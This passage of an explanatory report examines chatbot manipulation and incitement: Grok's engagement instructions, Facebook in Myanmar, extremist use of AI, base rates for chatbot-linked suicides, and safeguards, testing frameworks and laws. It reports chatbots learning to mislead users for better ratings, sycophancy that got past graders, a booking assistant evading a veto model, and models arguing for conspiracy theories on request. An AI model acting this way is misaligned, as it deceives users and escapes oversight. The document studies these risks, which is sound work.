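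Grok's behaviour loosely resembles specification gaming, though it looks more like a model following the wrong instructions when its instructions conflicted. The specification was the set of instructions, which used "engaging" as a proxy for something like "interesting and worth reading", and Grok met the wording in a way that xAI says it did not want. But nobody has shown that the replies raised a score. xAI attributed the behaviour to the instructions, not the underlying model, which would mean that Grok had not learned it from a reward for engagement.

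A less charitable reading is that Grok did roughly what its owner instructed it to do. A company that tells a chatbot to copy the tone of the people around it, on a network with plenty of extremists, can expect it to sound like an extremist some of the time. xAI says it found the responsible lines by experimenting with different instructions. That is the right method and gives better evidence of cause than screenshots do, but the company did not publish the results in enough detail for others to check them.

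People have also linked an engagement objective to incitement in the earlier and far graver case of Facebook in Myanmar. In August 2017, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. The mission called the company's response slow and ineffective. Later that year, Facebook acknowledged that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence.

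The mission had no doubt that hate speech, including on Facebook, had helped to create a climate that made people more receptive to calls for violence. However, it did not measure how far Facebook posts had led to attacks, and asked for an independent investigation of that question. It focused on what people posted and how slowly Facebook removed it. In 2022, Amnesty International went further, arguing that Facebook's ranking algorithms had actively spread the hatred by optimizing for engagement.

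The experiments on American feeds found only small effects on hostility, but they are not enough to determine what happened in Myanmar. Their participants had many other sources of news, and no army was using the platform to prepare the public for an atrocity. A feed that makes people slightly more hostile could matter much more where organised groups are ready to act on that hostility.

### Extremists as users

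Terrorist groups and their supporters use generative models deliberately, so this use is instructed manipulation. Most public information about it comes from governments and international bodies, which describe trends but rarely give counts.

*Terrorist propaganda is outpacing global efforts to stop it, UN report finds* (Global Issues, 2026) summarises a September 2026 report by the directorate that supports the UN Security Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee. The directorate found that propaganda has become part of how terrorist groups recruit, raise money and govern territory. It named AI as one of several emerging trends, alongside recruitment through gaming platforms, graphic footage of killings, and online subcultures that celebrate violence for its own sake. It also described an "acceleration gap", in which groups change their methods faster than governments can change their laws.

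Natalia Gherman, who heads the directorate, told the Security Council that extremists use social media and games to find vulnerable people, especially the young, and that AI and automated content are making this faster, larger in scale and more precise (Xinhua's *Terrorism becomes more fragmented and diffuse*, 2026). The UN Secretary-General reported that Da'esh (Islamic State) continues to use AI (United Nations, 2026). A UN guide for people who work to prevent extremism lists faster production of text, audio and video, and translation into many languages, as benefits of AI (Small Wars Journal's *AI and PCVE*, 2026). Other influence campaigns get the same benefits from generative models.

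Much of the AI-generated material described in Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) is hate speech and what the report calls "awful but lawful" content, because most AI tools refuse to produce anything illegal. Some users try to get round the refusals and share their methods. Extremists have also used chatbots to support recruitment and spread propaganda. Lawful material can still be useful to recruiters. Europol says that borderline content is often an entry point, and that some people then move on to private networks with explicit material.

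EU countries reported 486 arrests for terrorist offences in 2025. Europol's figures for each type of terrorism add up to 97 arrests for propaganda and 49 for incitement or threats. Europol does not say how many of these involved AI, so we can't tell from the totals whether models have increased incitement. The number of attacks, including failed and foiled ones, fell from 58 to 45 over the year, but too many other things affect attacks for this to be evidence that AI is harmless.

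In *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, Wells (2025) describes terrorist groups' adoption of generative AI as relatively slow, a more sceptical view than the official warnings might suggest. Several groups have experimented with it, mainly to improve things they already did. Official bodies have good access to intelligence but also a duty to warn early, and a warning that groups are using AI can be true even if few people are doing so.

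### How many cases would we expect anyway?

Case reports are good evidence that something can happen. One complete transcript is enough to refute the claim that a chatbot would never encourage a suicidal or violent user. Transcripts also preserve the order of events, which is how we know Chail bought his crossbow before he met Sarai.

Case reports, like chat logs, are weak evidence of cause. A jury may eventually decide that ChatGPT contributed to a death, but it would be judging whether that was more likely than not in one case, based on the evidence each side's lawyers chose to present. Case reports also can't show how often chatbots contribute to such harm, because families sue when they discover the chats, find them shocking and can get a lawyer, while conversations that talk someone out of suicide don't lead to lawsuits.

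To estimate a rate, we need to know how many people in crisis use chatbots. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives three estimates for users active in a given week. The Australian Psychological Society converted two of them into numbers of people, using a total of 800 million weekly users, and we converted the third the same way.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
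|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so we cannot add them up. OpenAI also warns that such rare signs are hard to measure and that its detectors produce false alarms. If 300 people in every million showed signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that found all of them but wrongly flagged 0.04 percent of everyone else would report about 700, or 0.07 percent, which is more than twice the true figure. A detector that missed many people would produce an estimate that was too low.

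None of these figures shows that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since many people turn to it because they are already unwell. But they do show how little a count of lawsuits can tell us. About 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide, according to the World Health Organization. If ChatGPT's users died at the same rate and the chatbot had no effect on them at all, the expected number would be

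800,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 72,000 deaths a year.

Many of those people would have used ChatGPT shortly before they died, and some would have told it how they felt. We should therefore expect a few dozen tragic transcripts even from a harmless chatbot, provided it sometimes replies badly.

The same calculation does not show that the companies' chatbots are harmless. If ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' risk of suicide by just 1 percent, it would cause or prevent about 720 deaths a year. Either effect would be far too small to notice among 72,000 deaths without a careful comparison, and the number of lawsuits could be the same in both cases.

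## Tests of safeguards, and the rules now in force

A company can try to make harms from its chatbot less likely even if it cannot count them. It can change what it rewards in training, or test each model for manipulation before release. Platforms can warn readers and remove fake accounts, and governments can ban some practices. Researchers have tested some of these measures much more thoroughly than others.

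### Changing what the system is rewarded for

The most direct remedy for learned manipulation is to change what the chatbot is rewarded for. One proposal is to ask people to rate advice after they know how it turned out. Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot whether a laptop will run her accounting software, and the chatbot doesn't know. If she rates the answer immediately, a confident yes will probably score higher than "I'm not sure", but a false yes will score badly if she waits until she has tried to install the software.

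Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *RLHS*, using chatbots that advised simulated shoppers. Training on immediate ratings made shoppers more satisfied but worse off, because the chatbots learned to mislead them about the products. The researchers then had a language model simulate what happened after the purchase before collecting ratings. Chatbots trained on these later ratings were more truthful and also helped human participants make better choices.

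A later rating helps only if the user has learned the truth by then. The shopper will find out about the laptop, but a man whose chatbot has convinced him that his neighbours are spies may never learn that they aren't. The Claude users who seemed to adopt a false belief and then gave a thumbs-up might well have given the same rating a month later.

Large platforms have used reflective judgements on real products. Goodrow (2021), in *On YouTube's recommendation system*, says that YouTube asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts only time spent on highly rated videos as "valued". Most viewers never answer, so a model predicts their ratings. This proxy should be closer to what viewers want than raw viewing time, but, as with a preference model, the system can still learn to raise the predicted ratings without satisfying viewers.

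Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) report in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that Facebook asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", then trained an algorithm to demote the bad ones. The algorithm reduced objectionable content, but people opened Facebook less often. The company adopted a weaker version that did not reduce visits, so it pursued the better objective only as far as engagement allowed.

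Replacing one engagement target with another may not help. In 2018, Facebook put less weight on viewing time and more on comments and other interactions between people. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes internal memos warning that the change rewarded outrage. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it cared more about whether ChatGPT's users got what they came for than about time spent or clicks. Outsiders cannot check how far this priority governs its training.

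OpenAI has also published results from penalizing sycophancy itself. In training GPT-5, released that same month, the company scored the model's answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. According to the model's system card, the rate of sycophantic answers on a test for sycophancy fell from 14.5 percent for GPT-4o to 5.2 percent for the main GPT-5 model. In early samples of real use, sycophancy fell by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users.

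This is encouraging evidence from a real product, though OpenAI did the grading. If similar graders supplied both the reward and the test result, the model could have learned flattery that both would miss, much as the booking assistant got past its veto model. Some users missed the old model so much that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. A company that removes flattery may therefore have to accept complaints from people who liked it.

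Researchers have tested penalties for changing users' preferences mainly in simulation. Carroll and colleagues' penalty worked well in simulation because they could calculate how each simulated user's tastes would have developed under random recommendations. A real company would have to estimate this, perhaps by giving some users random recommendations, which few users would enjoy. The penalty would also discourage beneficial changes, such as a music app helping a reluctant pupil to love the piano.

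### Testing the model before release

Companies can also test for manipulation before a launch, as OpenAI promised to do for sycophancy. They can have another model look for manipulative tactics in transcripts, a check that is easy enough to repeat for every version. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest several ways to build such classifiers, and also recommend red teaming, in which testers try to provoke the behaviour. But these tests do not measure the effect on people. In experiments that Akbulut and colleagues ran on Gemini, the number of manipulative cues did not reliably predict that effect.

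Google DeepMind includes such human experiments in its safety assessments. Its framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under the 17 April 2026 version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must also be reasonably likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The company calls the level exploratory and expects to revise it.

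The procedure works roughly as follows:

1. Before the first public release of a new frontier model, staff run "early warning" tests.
2. They compare the results with an alert threshold, which is meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level.
3. If the model crosses the threshold, they assess how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response.
4. If it reaches the critical level, they add safeguards such as further safety training, monitoring or account bans. They also write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body must agree before release.

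The framework also recommends protecting the model against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It does not recommend the strictest security, because harms from manipulation develop fairly slowly and society has other ways to defend itself.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concluded that the model had not reached the manipulation level or its alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro influenced people more than material made without generative AI did, but not significantly more than earlier models did. In the conspiracy experiments, the same model strengthened people's belief in false theories when told to. The two findings are compatible because a model can do this and still fall short of severe harm as the company defines it. "Level not reached" therefore doesn't mean that the model will refuse to mislead people.

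The level also covers only misuse, where someone instructs the model to manipulate. A chatbot that learned to flatter lonely users because flattery raised its reward would not fit the definition, however persuasive it became. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) keeps the same division, placing manipulation, including outside groups' tests of it, under misuse and specification gaming under loss of control. Learned manipulation belongs to both categories, and a tester responsible for only one could easily miss it.

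The April update added "tracked" levels for significant but less than severe harm, but only for weapons of mass destruction and for risks from AI research and misalignment. Manipulation has no such level, although Google DeepMind says it may add others. The company can also consider what rival models already do when it decides whether a release adds much risk. If every developer reasoned this way, each could call its own contribution small. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk considers the update an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

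OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction and no longer assesses persuasion separately. In its first Preparedness Framework, a trial version from December 2023, it made persuasion one of four risks it tracked, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. Recent models had reached "medium" risk for persuasion by the time the separate assessments ended, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

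OpenAI made the change on 15 April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it would track a risk only if the risk was plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Persuasion probably fits the last condition least well, since opinions usually shift gradually and can shift back. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

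thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion had not even become a "research category", the group for risks that OpenAI was still learning to measure. A critic quoted by Fortune (2025) called the change a mistake, given how persuasive the models were becoming. An outside safety researcher told Fortune that it seemed reasonable, because persuasion is hard to assess before release and harder to define than help with a biological weapon.

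Nine days later, OpenAI began releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o. OpenAI might not have caught the problem under the old persuasion category, because that category covered how well a model could change people's minds, and a sycophantic model mostly agrees with what they already think.

OpenAI has not restored manipulation to its list of tracked risks, but its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a newer document written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, includes harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. The framework sets out three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, and OpenAI does not yet estimate how likely or severe the harm would be. The company argues that monitoring after release often works better than testing a model beforehand, especially against influence operations.

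The Preparedness Framework also remains in use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, applies it to a new model and links to the April 2025 update. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company is revising the framework, but because of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

OpenAI's argument is fairly strong for instructed manipulation. An influence campaign's success depends on its accounts and audience, which no test of the model can reproduce, and OpenAI has caught several campaigns by watching how people use its products. The argument is weaker for learned manipulation, because an update that makes a model flatter its users can reach hundreds of millions of people before anyone has analysed the logs. The two companies' approaches would work better together than alone.

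xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes harmful manipulation among the dangerous capabilities it assesses, along with cyberattacks and weapons. Outsiders can test, without human participants, whether models agree to manipulate people. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that in August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus tried to persuade users of controversial claims and conspiracy theories nearly every time they were asked. In the later test, GPT and Claude models had improved and Gemini had got worse. A company can evidently train a model to refuse such requests, so the differences between models partly reflect their developers' choices.

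### Labels, warnings and fake accounts

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a label puts readers on their guard once an AI-written message reaches them. The study showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95 percent of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds.

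Labels do affect how people judge news headlines. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, found that labelling headlines as AI-generated made people rate them as less accurate and less worth sharing. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling headlines false. The two studies' results may differ because readers can weigh an argument's reasons for themselves but have to take a headline largely on trust.

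The AI label lowered trust in true headlines as well as false ones, so a platform that labelled everything might make people more sceptical without making them better informed. Disclosing a commercial motive made no measurable difference in the savings experiment from Bayreuth.

Warnings about accuracy work better. In *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, Martel and Rand (2024) combined 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. Warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6 percent and willingness to share them by 24.7 percent. Even among the people who trusted fact-checkers least, the reductions were 12.9 and 16.7 percent. But readers may take the absence of a warning as a sign of truth, as Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found in *The Implied Truth Effect*. If a campaign uses a model to produce thousands of stories, most will go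 unchecked and so carry no warning.

Fact-checkers also need to see a claim before they can warn anyone about it, so they can check a viral post but not a private conversation with a chatbot. A second model could check the chatbot's claims as it makes them, but might not detect what the chatbot leaves out.

To find influence operations, platforms can look for accounts that act together. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic method. An analyst records traces of behaviour, such as the links or images each account shares and when it posts them, then connects accounts with unusually similar traces and looks for tight clusters. The analyst gives rare traces more weight because unrelated accounts often share the same popular news story, but fifty accounts that post the same obscure link within a minute are probably working together.

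This method can work even when software cannot recognise AI-written text. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. Some had revealed this by posting its standard refusals. The best available text detectors could not tell these accounts from human ones, but the accounts could be identified by how they replied to and reposted one another.

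A more careful operator would filter out the refusals and vary the accounts' habits. Coordination also doesn't prove deception, because real campaigners often agree to post the same message at the same time. A platform therefore needs other evidence, such as shared devices or false identities, before it removes anyone. Platforms hold much of this evidence, which outside researchers usually lack.

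### The law in Europe and California

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour, or aims to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also cause them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

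The ban applies to techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, so it can also cover manipulation that a model learned in training. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

National authorities enforce the ban, and several countries were late in appointing them. No regulator appears to have fined a chatbot company under Article 5 yet. Regulators have sometimes been able to act sooner under older laws. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker €5 million for handling personal data unlawfully and failing to check users' ages, not for manipulation.

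Developers of the most capable models have further duties under the Act. They can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. The code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, which it describes as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying duties.

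Companies still have some freedom to interpret the code. OpenAI defines the risk as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, without mentioning beliefs. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. These are all instructed manipulation. Its general examples of severe harm are more than 50 deaths, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that made millions of people slightly more dependent or more hostile might never cause an incident that severe.

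California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is an AI. Operators must also have a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and for referring users at risk to crisis services. If they know that a user is a minor, they must send a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that the user should take a break.

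Anyone injured by an operator's violation of these rules can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Starting in July 2027, operators must report annually to the state on referrals to crisis services. An earlier draft would also have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage people to use the chatbot more. Legislators removed that provision, which came closest to regulating the chatbot's training objective. The final law mostly regulates what the chatbot discloses and how it responds in a crisis, so a company can comply and still train its chatbot for engagement.

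### Many small harms

Suppose a shopping assistant learns to steer ten million people towards products that cost €4 more than the ones they would otherwise have chosen. Together they lose

10,000,000 × €4 = €40 million,

but nobody has suffered significant harm in the ordinary sense. Akbulut and colleagues make the general point that low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society, and that Article 5 and the code both define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes.

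A regulator could still try to use Article 5. It covers harm to a group as well as to one person, and the Act's preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time. But the regulator would also have to show that people made decisions they would not otherwise have made. A randomised comparison could show this for the ten million as a whole without identifying any customer who was misled, but only the company could easily run such a comparison.

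Consumer law fills part of the gap. The EU's rules on unfair commercial practices have no threshold of significant harm, so they could cover the shopping assistant. They offer little protection against small harms such as a worse opinion of a political opponent or a slightly less satisfying friendship.

Lowering the threshold would close more of the gap, but it could also suppress persuasion that people want. El-Sayed and colleagues note that many people willingly use persuasive services to learn a skill or lose weight. A health chatbot that warns a smoker about cancer appeals to fear, but it also gives him a good reason to stop. A cautious company might respond to a strict rule by making its chatbot refuse to argue for anything, which would also prevent conversations like those in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories.

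The Act's preamble answers part of this objection by exempting lawful advertising and psychological treatment that a patient has agreed to. Legislators could also regulate how companies train and test their products, without judging individual messages or deciding which arguments a chatbot may make. For example, they could require a company that rewards engagement to measure whether its chatbot makes users feel guilty for leaving, and to publish the result. Such a rule would still allow the smoker to get his warning. It would take companies some effort and might cover only the tactics it named, but it would not depend on first finding someone who had been badly harmed.
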